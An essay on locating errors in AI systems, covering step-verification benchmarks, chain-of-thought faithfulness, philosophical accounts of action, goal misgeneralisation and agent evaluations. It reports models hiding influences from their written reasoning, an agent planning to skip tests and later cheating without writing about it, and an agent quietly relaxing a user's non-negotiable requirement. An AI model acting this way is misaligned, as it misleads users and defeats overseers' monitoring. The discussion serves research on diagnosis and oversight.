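*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of whether a model can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions that language models wrote to mathematical problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. One problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two have opposite signs. This turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The next step validly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the earlier error has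 already ruled out the correct answer, 152.

At least three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in one or two more, and discarded the solution if no three experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the test leaves out many cases where the location of the error is most open to dispute.

The score combines two accuracies. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then

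F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that accepts 90% of correct solutions but locates only 30% of the errors scores 45, below the simple average of 60. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9.

A harder test followed a year later. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, used 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of which call for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading them. Scores for finding the first wrong step were much lower:

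| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained to grade steps | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. Pandit and colleagues also found that the wording of the request affected the scores. When they asked for a verdict on every step and used the first step marked wrong as the answer, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 62.8, although some weaker models did worse.

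Gemini 2.5 Pro was least successful at catching errors in its own solutions, yet it was one of the nine models that rejected all of their own invalid inferences when Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested them. The tasks differ in two ways. An olympiad proof is harder to check than a line of formal logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had also already picked out the suspect line, and recognising an error when someone points to it is much easier than finding it in a long text.

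Small models do little better than guessing when they look for the faulty step in a hard problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two such models on flawed ProcessBench solutions. The models found the faulty step in about half of the school exercises but only a third of the hardest problems, where guessing from position alone would succeed 22.5% of the time.

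Results from 2026 suggest that stronger models still miss many errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark all the wrong steps in the Hard2Verify solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the wrong steps. With Pandit and colleagues' original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than the 85.8 GPT-5 scored the year before.

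These scores are higher than those for the first wrong step, but they measure something different because the graders marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake. This counts one bad inference several times, so the test for the first wrong step is more useful for diagnosis.

Checking whole proofs is difficult too. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs, of which 74 contained errors of reasoning. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict.

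Researchers can avoid disputes over where an error lies by planting it themselves. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) pairs 225 pieces of medical reasoning with corrupted copies of each, and treats the position of the planted error as the right answer. But Pandit and colleagues point out that planted errors may not resemble those that models make on their own.

Even when the first error is correctly located, it may not be an error of inference. Zheng and colleagues count a misunderstanding of the problem as a wrong step, and they did not ask their experts to record the type of error because they found the types too hard to separate. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) did record types, for models that answer questions about sound recordings. Errors in early steps were mostly perceptual, such as reporting a sound that was not there, and reasoning errors became more common later. The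 first error usually came around the second or third step, so in these tasks it would often be perceptual.

### The chain of thought as evidence

An investigator who finds a wrong step in a model's written reasoning still has to establish whether that step led to the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps even in solutions that reached the right answer, in 3.5% of such solutions for school exercises and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems. Some of these errors were gaps in the justification, which need not change the result.

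Experiments with hidden cues provide more direct evidence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for a new question when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it that did not mention the pattern. Someone diagnosing the error from that reasoning would have blamed whichever step looked weakest, although the pattern had swayed the answer.

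In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left it out. They acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

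There is some evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it tested only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint, so the problem does not arise only with artificial prompts.

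*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who trained probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word were as accurate as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied afterwards were more accurate. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that the second model did not get from the text. The early probes may have succeeded partly by recognising questions on which the model is easily swayed, which would tell an investigator less about how it reached a particular answer.

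Many reasoning models produce a long working text before a shorter answer for the user, and an investigator who sees only the answer may miss an influence that the working text records. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in cases where they had followed a misleading hint. Some acknowledged the hint in the working text but not in the answer, while the reverse almost never happened.

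A model's written reasoning can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent planned to cheat by skipping software tests, and the plan was evident in its chain of thought. But the same research found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to cheat without writing about it. How far an investigator can rely on the written reasoning therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model.

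Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written reasoning step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, rephrasing it or inserting mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a serious mistake, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Lie to Me* reports that the results of these tests vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one task does not show that the written reasoning on another is reliable.

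An investigator can use the same method on a failure by correcting the first wrong step and letting the model continue from there. If the model then reaches the right answer, and repeated runs without the correction do not, the written error probably contributed to the failure. If the answer is still wrong, either the model is not relying on the written reasoning or it makes another error later. Without this test, a written error shows only that the text has a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow. Written reasoning without errors does not prove that the inference was sound, because the model may have reached its answer some other way.

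## Errors in choosing and carrying out an action

A system can represent its situation correctly, draw a sound conclusion and still do the wrong thing. The delivery robot might detect the pedestrian, predict that they will step backwards and rank braking as the best action, but drive on anyway. Several different faults between ranking the actions and carrying one out could cause this, and philosophers had distinguished most of them long before such robots existed.

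### Anscombe's shopping list

In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record differs from what is in the man's basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list differs from the basket, the mistake is in what the man did. For example, if the list says butter and he buys margarine, changing the word on the list would not correct his mistake.

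A robot has both kinds of list. Its map is like the detective's record, so if a bollard is missing from the map, the map is wrong. Its planned path is like the shopper's list. If the path goes to the left of the bollard and the robot drives to the right, the error is in the driving, and redrawing the path afterwards would not correct it.

It can be unclear whether a sentence written by a language-model agent is a plan or a report. Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "the invoice goes to Anna", and the invoice went to Anton. If the line was a plan, the agent sent the invoice to the wrong person. If it was a report, the agent may have sent the invoice correctly and then described it wrongly.

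Many philosophers describe Anscombe's contrast as one of *direction of fit*. A belief ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit a desire or an intention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing the contents of his basket.

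Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that direction of fit is a hopeless idea and a misreading of Anscombe. The two directions don't mirror each other as they are supposed to, because a false belief is always defective, while an unfulfilled desire need not be a fault in anything. For example, nothing has gone wrong if someone has an unwelcome desire to commit murder out of curiosity and does not act on it.

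It is also odd to hold the world responsible for failing to match what someone wants. Frost imagines trying on last year's jeans and complaining that they ought to fit. The complaint is petulant because jeans cannot notice the demand or do anything about it. Only the person acting can, so we assess her action. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was comparing a state with an event, namely a belief, which is correct if it is true, with a performance, which is correct if the person does what she has in mind to do.

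A system can fail to reach its goal without making a mistake in choosing or carrying out an action. Anscombe gave the example of a man who looks for shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, and comes home without any. She denied that he makes a mistake in performance. Likewise, a delivery robot that cannot reach a customer because the only bridge is closed may have chosen its actions and driven well.

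A mistake in performance is not always a mistake of choice. As Frost notes, the shopper may have mistaken the margarine for butter. In that case he chose correctly given what he thought he was holding, and his error was one of representation. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone holds that all mistakes in performance come from false beliefs. Anscombe disagreed, and described saying to herself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Frost adds the case of someone who stubs her thumb on the side of the machine, even though she may know where the button is and where her thumb was when she began.

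Frost also points out that someone who is still acting may not have made a mistake yet. The shopper with margarine in his basket can put it back before he pays. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open the right one, so an odd step in the middle of a log may not be what made the run fail.

### Excuses, weakness of will and slips

In *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin (1956) distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility. If an automated car mounts the kerb to avoid a child, its makers can offer a justification, and an investigator who accepts it has no error to locate.

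In one of Austin's examples, a man means to shoot his own donkey but kills his neighbour's. If he misidentified the animal he aimed at, he shot it by mistake. If he correctly identified his own donkey and aimed at it, but the animals moved as he fired, he shot the neighbour's by accident.

Austin also divided action into stages, among them gathering intelligence, planning, deciding and carrying out. He included one that is easy to overlook, the *appreciation* of the situation. A general may have excellent intelligence and excellent principles and still adopt a disastrous plan, because he did not arrange and weigh the facts in a way that let him apply his principles. Thoughtless people often fail in the same way. A guest who talks at length about his pay rise, knowing that his host has just lost her job, has the facts but does not consider what they mean for the conversation. An AI system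 makes a comparable error of inference when it represents the relevant facts but does not work out what they mean for its task.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished ignorance of particular circumstances from ignorance of what is worth doing. His examples of the first kind include Merope, a queen in Greek tragedy who mistook her son for an enemy. He counted an act done from this kind of ignorance as involuntary if the person later regretted it, but he did not extend this to people who knew the circumstances and were wrong about what to aim at.

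Aristotle treated acting against one's better judgement, or *akrasia*, as a separate problem. Some akratic people deliberate and then fail to keep to their conclusion, while others act on impulse without deliberating. He compared the akratic person to a city that has good laws but does not apply them, and the wicked person to a city that applies bad laws.

Aristotle also saw that it is hard to tell what an akratic person believes. Someone overcome by passion may say what she ought to do, but he thought this proved little, because people in that condition can also recite scientific proofs or verses of Empedocles. The same doubt arises when a language model writes down the right conclusion and then does something else.

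The philosopher Santiago Amaya has written about slips, in which a person's judgement and intention are sound but they do the wrong thing. For example, a man driving to the shop may turn towards his office out of habit, even though he knows where the shop is and still intends to go there.

### Four faults and how to test for them

These distinctions give four kinds of fault in choosing or carrying out an action. In the table, the shopper can see both products, knows which is which, and has "butter" on his list.

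| Fault | What the shopper does | A test for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's own conclusion | Concludes that he should take the butter, and takes the margarine | Change the stated conclusion and see whether the action changes |
| Acting on a wrong goal | Looks for the cheapest spread instead of following the list | Create cases in which the intended goal and the suspected one require different actions |
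| Slip in selecting the action | Means to take the butter, and reaches for the margarine beside it | Repeat the run, then rename or rearrange the options |
| Failed execution | Reaches for the butter and drops it | Compare the command with what happened |

Investigators can test whether an agent's action depends on its stated conclusion by changing that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues ran the same kind of test on written reasoning. Suppose an agent writes that option A is better but takes option B. If it takes B whatever conclusion the investigator substitutes, it may have been acting on an unwritten conclusion that favoured B, and the investigator would have to look for an error in inference or in the goal. If the action follows the written conclusion in most comparable runs but not in this one, something probably overrode the conclusion, which is closer to akrasia (acting against one's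 own judgement).

Repeating the task helps to identify slips because a stray selection tends not to recur, while a wrong goal keeps producing the same result. However, two tools with nearly identical names can cause the same slip repeatedly. Renaming them should help an agent that confused the names, but an agent with the wrong goal will still pick the same tool.

Aristotle's remark about regret suggests another check. An investigator can show the agent the result of its action without comment and see whether the agent reverses the action. Asking a question such as "are you sure?" would make the check unreliable, because a model may abandon a correct action when a user seems to doubt it.

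To identify failed execution, an investigator has to know where choice ended and execution began. Anscombe imagined a man who directs the construction of a building by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting reports. Özaltun (2016) argues in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that this man, not the workmen who carry the doors and pillars, is the agent, because he settles what to do next. Work can be divided similarly in a household robot, with a language model issuing the command to put a cup in the sink and a controller working out the grip. If the cup falls because the grip was poor, the controller carried out the language model's choice badly, but it also made a bad choice of grip.

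Frost argues that people determine, within limits, how their actions divide into smaller ones by what they treat as a separate success or failure. An engineer can look for similar divisions in the robot's actions by checking which alternatives its software compared. If the controller compared several grips and chose a weak one, it made an error of choice. If it chose a good grip and the motor lost power, only the execution failed.

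Anscombe's director could not look at the building, so he would also need what she called a superhuman imagination to know how far it had got. A software agent that issues ten commands without reading any of the results cannot see its progress either, and it lacks such an imagination. If the third command fails, the agent may choose the remaining seven correctly for the situation it assumes, which is not the actual one. The run then contains a failed execution followed by an error of representation, and a log of the commands alone would show neither.

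### Pursuing the wrong goal

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated what they called *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to ignore the coin and run to the end.

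In training, the same moves had led to both the coin and the end of the level, so the reward could not distinguish the two goals. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully in the new levels, so it had not stopped working altogether. But its behaviour, much like the frog's, fits two explanations. The agent may have recognised the coin and pursued a different goal, or it may have represented the wall at the end as the thing that earned the reward. Moving the coin and the wall separately would show which one the agent heads for. Researchers would have to probe and edit the network's activations to find out whether it represents the coin at all.

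Rohin Shah and colleagues described further cases later that year. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected penalties.

In both experiments the researchers rewarded the right thing, but the agent learned something else. A *badly specified goal* is a different error, in which the designers reward the wrong behaviour. An investigator can tell these errors apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the designers' own measure. The CoinRun agent scores badly whenever it misses the coin, but a delivery robot whose settings penalise lateness more than bumping into people scores well when it drives into someone to arrive on time.

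Whether that robot made an error depends on the standard. It took the action its settings ranked highest, so by those settings it made no error. Judged by what its makers should have wanted, it made an error of choice, because the fault lies in its goals. It did follow its instructions, and following them more exactly would only make it hit people more reliably.

An agent can also weaken its goal partway through a task. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated world based on six real cities, where they used tools such as map search to answer requests about places and journeys. One user wanted dinner near Kabukicho, in Tokyo, and said that gluten-free food was non-negotiable. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 searched for gluten-free restaurants and found none. It then searched for "fine dining western" and "Italian French", reasoning that such places were more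 likely to accommodate dietary restrictions. It finally recommended a hotel and asked the user to phone to confirm the gluten-free options.

The agent mentioned the requirement in its recommendation, so it had not lost track of it, but it had stopped treating it as a condition that the place must meet. A user who calls something non-negotiable needs to hear that the search found no confirmed option, even if the answer could be defended as an honest best guess and the hotel may well serve gluten-free food.

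### Models that state one thing and do another

In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues reported a *knowing-doing gap* in small language models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The models had to choose repeatedly between levers with unknown average payouts. A good player often pulls the lever that has paid best so far, but also tries neglected levers in case they are better. A standard way to balance the two is to give each lever a score, which in one common form is

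score = average payout so far + √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of pulls and *n* is the number of pulls of that lever. Suppose that after 20 pulls, lever A has paid 0.6 on average over 16 pulls and lever B has paid 0.5 over 4. Lever A scores about 1.03 and lever B about 1.37, so the rule recommends B, even though A has paid better.

Schmied and colleagues found that the models often worked out such scores correctly and then pulled the lever with the best average anyway. This looks like akrasia, but the researchers had told the models to use the rule, so a model could have completed the calculation as an exercise while something else determined its choice, as with the verses of Empedocles. The gap narrowed after further training that rewarded the models for good choices made after written reasoning, which fits the idea that they could already do the calculation but did not reliably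 use the result. The models were small even for 2025, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often current systems behave this way.

Zhou and colleagues studied a related fault in nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 149 of their tasks, something relevant changed while the agent was working, such as a restaurant closing or the user adding a requirement. They define *decision inertia* as keeping an earlier decision despite recognising that a change has made it invalid.

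Most agents did not get far enough to show decision inertia. When the simulated world contained only changes that mattered to the task, agents observed all the necessary ones in just 14.1% of runs. Of the failures that Zhou and colleagues classified, 79.4% came mainly from not checking for changes, so the agents lacked evidence because of what they had chosen to look up. Decision inertia and three further faults were the main causes of the remaining 20.6%. The three further faults were misjudging whether a change mattered, applying a change to the wrong place, time or person, and making a new plan that broke another requirement.

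These figures depend partly on the judgement of language models. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed causes for each failure and Claude Opus 5 selected one. Human reviewers then screened the results. Each failed run was assigned only one main cause, so a run counted as a failure to notice one change could also include a bad response to another change that was not counted.

The runs in which agents did observe every necessary change come closer to testing the gap between conclusion and action. The published percentages for these runs imply the following breakdown:

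| | Correct final decision | Wrong final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reported every change correctly | 40.3% | 36.4% |
| Did not | 2.8% | 20.5% |

Nearly half of the runs with a correct report therefore ended in a wrong decision. These errors should not all be counted as inertia. To pass the reporting check, an agent had to reproduce each message word for word, and it can copy out "the restaurant now closes at 19:00" without concluding that dinner there at eight is impossible, which would be a failure of appreciation in Austin's sense. Other agents may have dropped the old plan and then chosen a replacement that broke a different requirement. The scoring also compared most decisions with a reference answer instead of rechecking each requirement, so it may have rejected some workable alternatives.

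It would be stronger evidence of inertia if an agent wrote that its old plan no longer works and then submitted that plan. A researcher would still have to check whether such statements normally affect what the agent submits, because a model's reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

Zhou and colleagues also ran three of the models with every necessary update delivered to them automatically. The average success rate was 21.9% when nothing changed, 16.3% when the agents received the updates, and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. Having to find the changes therefore lowered the success rate more (by 9.1 percentage points) than having to use them (5.6 points). The smaller drop cannot be due to unseen changes, but it may partly reflect harder tasks, since an agent that has to revise a plan has more to do.

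Another of their tests may have caught some slips. Agents had to identify a place from a picture and other clues, select it with a map tool, and then name it in their reply to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 selected the right place in 41.7% of the tasks but named it in only 33.3%. So in at least 8.4% of the tasks, it selected the right place but gave the user a wrong name or none. A wrong name looks like a slip, but a missing one may only mean that the run ended early.

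### Noting the danger and advising delay

ChatGPT Health is a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department. The only emergencies in the main test were a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. In 33 of 64 responses to these emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

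The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the service described slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised waiting. It also wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Several responses called the attack moderate. Advice to wait a day or two is consistent with that assessment, so the service misinterpreted the warning sign rather than acting against its own conclusion.

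Some responses said the attack was not clearly life-threatening at that moment, so another possible explanation is that the service estimated the danger correctly but required near-certainty before sending anyone to hospital. In that case its inference was sound, but it gave too little weight to the harm of missing an emergency. Researchers could investigate this by asking the service, separately from its advice, for the probability that the patient will get worse within a day. The test format may also have contributed, because the service had to pick one level and could not give conditional advice, such as to wait unless the breathing got worse.

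The five errors on diabetic ketoacidosis all occurred when the description included laboratory results. When it gave only symptoms, all 16 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. In the five wrong responses, the service recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but treated it as manageable outside hospital, and in some explanations it described other laboratory values as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it confused the condition, which is by definition an emergency, with high blood sugar. If so, the advice again followed from a mistaken conclusion. The service sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses to a further set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, so a general reluctance to do so does not explain the errors.

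The study also found that the service's crisis helpline banner did not always match its written replies. For one patient who reported suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. The recommended urgency stayed the same, and at least one reply without the banner referred directly to the suicidal thoughts. If the model that wrote the replies also controlled the banner, it recognised the problem and failed to act on it. But if a separate program controlled the banner, that program may have missed the danger.

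## The pragmatist case against separate stages

Asking whether ChatGPT Health missed a danger or failed to act on it assumes that recognising a danger and acting on it are separate, successive events. Pragmatists have questioned this assumption since the 1890s. Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s and explains thought by its role in action. Some pragmatists attack the division into perception, inference and action, while others defend a version of it.

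### The child and the candle

In the late nineteenth century, psychologists borrowed the idea of the reflex arc from physiology. In a reflex arc, one nerve carries a signal to a centre, and another carries a signal from the centre to a muscle. Psychologists described behaviour in general the same way, as a sensation, then an idea, then a movement. Dewey objected in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896) that they were cutting a single activity into three pieces and then having to explain how the pieces fit together.

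His main example came from William James. A child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns her fingers and pulls her hand back. On the reflex-arc account, the light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, then the burn is a new stimulus and pulling back is a new response. Dewey's argument against this account runs as follows:

1. Seeing is already something the child does. She turns her head and moves her eyes, and these movements affect what she sees. The episode therefore begins with looking, and not with a sensation of light.
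2. Seeing and reaching control each other. The sight of the candle guides her hand, and she has to keep her eyes on the candle for her hand to get there.
3. The response changes what she sees. After the burn, she sees a light that hurts when touched. If the pain had no connection with the seeing, she could not learn from it.
4. The process is therefore a circuit. Each movement alters the stimulus as well as responding to it.
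5. "Stimulus" and "response" name the parts that events play in reaching some end. They are not two kinds of event, and one event can play both parts.

Dewey supported the first steps with another case. A sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading, someone hunting and someone keeping watch alone at night, because what they were already doing affects what they hear. If the watchman runs, he is running from the sound, so it continues to guide him.

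The fifth step matters most for locating errors. Suppose a delivery robot turns its camera towards a noise. The turn carries out a choice to look and also begins perception for the next decision. If the camera turns too far and misses a cyclist, we could call this a failure of execution or a case of missing evidence, depending on which decision we are examining.

Dewey also described when people themselves separate stimulus from response. In his example, a child who has reached for bright lights before has sometimes had fun, sometimes found food and sometimes burned herself, so now she hesitates. According to Dewey, asking whether to reach is the same as asking "what sort of a bright light have we here?", so she settles what she is seeing and what to do about it together.

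Dewey's argument rules out a fixed sequence in which perception finishes before action starts, but it still allows different kinds of error within the circuit of perception and action. A child who grabs a flame because she takes it for a toy has misidentified it, unlike a child who recognises the flame and grabs it on a dare. Dewey can accept this difference because he still distinguished stimulus from response by their function.

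He also warned against what he called the psychological or historical fallacy, which is to describe a process in terms that apply only to its finished result. Investigators can easily make this mistake after a crash. They might write that the robot classified the person as a bag, predicted that the bag would stay put and drove on, when the label may have switched between "bag" and "person" several times a second while the robot was already moving.

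### What Hurley and Brooks rejected

A century later, the philosopher Susan Hurley attacked what she called the input-output picture. Fernández, reviewing her book *Consciousness in Action* under the same title, explains that in this picture perception supplies information from the environment, bodily movements are the output, and the mind is whatever turns one into the other. Nanay, in *Perception, cognition, action*, lists the same view as the "Classical Sandwich model", in which thought lies between perception and action.

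Even if perception and action are separate stages, we can still move in order to see. Noe (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, compares this to a photographer who carries a camera up a hill. The climb makes the photograph possible but isn't part of it. Hurley thought perception and action were more closely connected than that. *Hurley’s Transcendental Enactivism* distinguishes her causal claim that sensory input and motor output depend on each other from her stronger claim that nothing could perceive unless it could also act.

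Times Higher Education's *Self emerges from the myths*, another review of the book, reports Hurley's objection to equating perception and action with causal input and output. A whole person perceives and acts, while inputs and outputs belong to the person's nervous system, and the two distinctions don't match. For example, seeing includes commands to the eye muscles, which are outputs, and gripping a cup includes signals from the fingers, which are inputs. In *The Reappearing Self*, the book's introduction, Hurley (1998) adds that people neglect the route from output back to input through the environment, although it is as complex as the route from input to output.

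The causal claim alone makes faults harder for an engineer to diagnose. If a drone's motors shake its camera, the images blur and the detector misses a branch. The symptom appears at the input even though the fault is in the motors, so an investigator cannot assume that whatever goes wrong near the sensors is a perceptual fault. But neither of Hurley's claims implies that misperceiving a branch is the same mistake as seeing it and flying into it.

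Rodney Brooks's objection came from building robots. In his layered design, one layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander and a third sends it to explore. Each layer has its own route from sensors to motors, and a higher layer can override a lower one. The robot has no central world model to inspect, so if it hits a chair, the investigator would first ask which layer was in control, then what that layer's sensors returned and what command it sent.

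Brooks rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional scheme in which a robot keeps an objective model with an entry for each object, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Critics have sometimes taken him to deny that robots need any representation of the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his reply that this criticism is invalid.

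His robots can therefore still make errors of representation, though an investigator has to look for them one layer at a time. Errors of choice are harder to find because the robots store no goal to compare with the action. The order of priority among the layers partly takes the place of a goal. If the exploring layer overrides the avoiding layer just as the robot nears the chair, the sensors may have worked perfectly and the fault lies in the priorities.

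### Peirce on belief and doubt

Peirce, whose view of perceptual judgement also blurred the line between seeing and concluding, described a belief as a rule for action, or a habit, in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878). Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin is disposed to walk round it, call back her dog and warn other people. Doubt is the uneasy state of having no settled rule, and it prompts us to inquire until we have a belief we can act on again.

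The doubt can be tiny, as in Peirce's example of a tram passenger who finds a five-cent coin and five single cents in his purse and has to decide which to hand over. More serious doubt comes from surprise. A person climbing the stairs in the dark puts her foot down for a step that isn't there, and only then learns that she was relying on a false belief about the number of steps. Peirce denied that we can produce real doubt just by deciding to question something. As long as our actions turn out as expected, we usually have no reason to check the beliefs behind them.

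On this account, beliefs that would lead to the same actions in every circumstance are the same belief. A delivery robot's labels "bag" and "suitcase" would differ only in name if its software always treated bags and suitcases alike. The labels "bag" and "person" differ in more than name, because the robot gives way to people at crossings. But a mistaken label can go unnoticed for months if the robot never meets a situation where the difference matters.

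The stumble on the stairs also shows how little we can learn from a surprise alone. The climber knows that something she relied on was wrong, but she has to inquire further to find out what. She may have miscounted the steps, remembered a different staircase or lifted her foot too high.

### Does success reveal what a belief means?

Frank Ramsey based a theory of truth on the link between belief and action. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because it believes they are poisonous. In a passage quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), he explains that the chicken's actions are useful if and only if the caterpillars really are poisonous. The chicken's state therefore counts as the belief that they are poisonous, and it is true if and only if they are. Ramsey proposed this only for simple beliefs, not for those people express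 in words.

In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On his account, called *success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. The theory would be useful for diagnosing a neural network because it doesn't require labels for the network's internal states. We could find out what a state represents by checking when the actions it causes succeed.

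However, an action usually depends on many beliefs. If a woman goes to the kitchen cupboard for cookies and comes back without any, she may have been wrong about where the cookies were, which cupboard she was opening or whether her children had been home. Simon Blackburn made this point against Whyte, noting that someone can be right about one fact and still have other false beliefs that misdirect her action.

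The standard reply is to compare many actions that share one belief. Nanay likens this to solving simultaneous equations:

B₁, B₂ and B₃ are true → action A₁ succeeds

B₁, B₄ and B₅ are true → action A₂ succeeds

B₁, B₆ and B₇ are true → action A₃ succeeds

If B₁ is the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard, it contributes to fetching them, telling a guest where they are and leaving them off the shopping list. Its truth condition is what it contributes to the success of all three actions.

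The comparison also needs a way to tell what the person wants, since the same result can satisfy one desire and frustrate another. Whyte suggested that the content of a basic desire is the outcome that makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. But he saw that imitation cherries could do both for someone who wants real cherries and can't tell the two apart. Training left the CoinRun agent's goal ambiguous in the same way.

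In "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), Robert Brandom raised the further difficulty that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. The woman may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, but someone has locked the door. She had no false belief about the lock because she never thought about it. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and the locked door makes this *no-impediment belief* false.

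Brandom replied that this rescues the principle only by making it trivial. If we credit every agent with the belief that nothing will stop it, every failure involves a false belief, whatever went wrong. This would be a serious problem for failure attribution, because execution errors would no longer be a separate category. When a robot's wheels slide on wet leaves, for example, we would have to say that it misrepresented the ground because it "assumed" that the wheels would grip.

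In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) considers the charge of triviality too quick, because we can still learn something by comparing different actions based on the same belief. But he finds a deeper problem with the comparison. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She can use the water to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the meal, and salt in the water would spoil only the calibration, so comparing the two actions removes both obstacles from the content of her belief. Very low air pressure would spoil both the meal and the calibration, so the comparison can't remove it. However many actions we compare, they may all share another obstacle.

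He adds that this problem is worst for young children and animals, because they use each representation for only a few actions. The same is true of many robots. If a delivery robot uses the label "bag" only to decide how closely to pass, we cannot tell from its successes whether the label means "bag" or "thing that will stay where it is".

Nanay's own reply gives up the guarantee. He claims only that a correct representation makes success more likely:

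P(success | representation correct) > P(success | representation incorrect)

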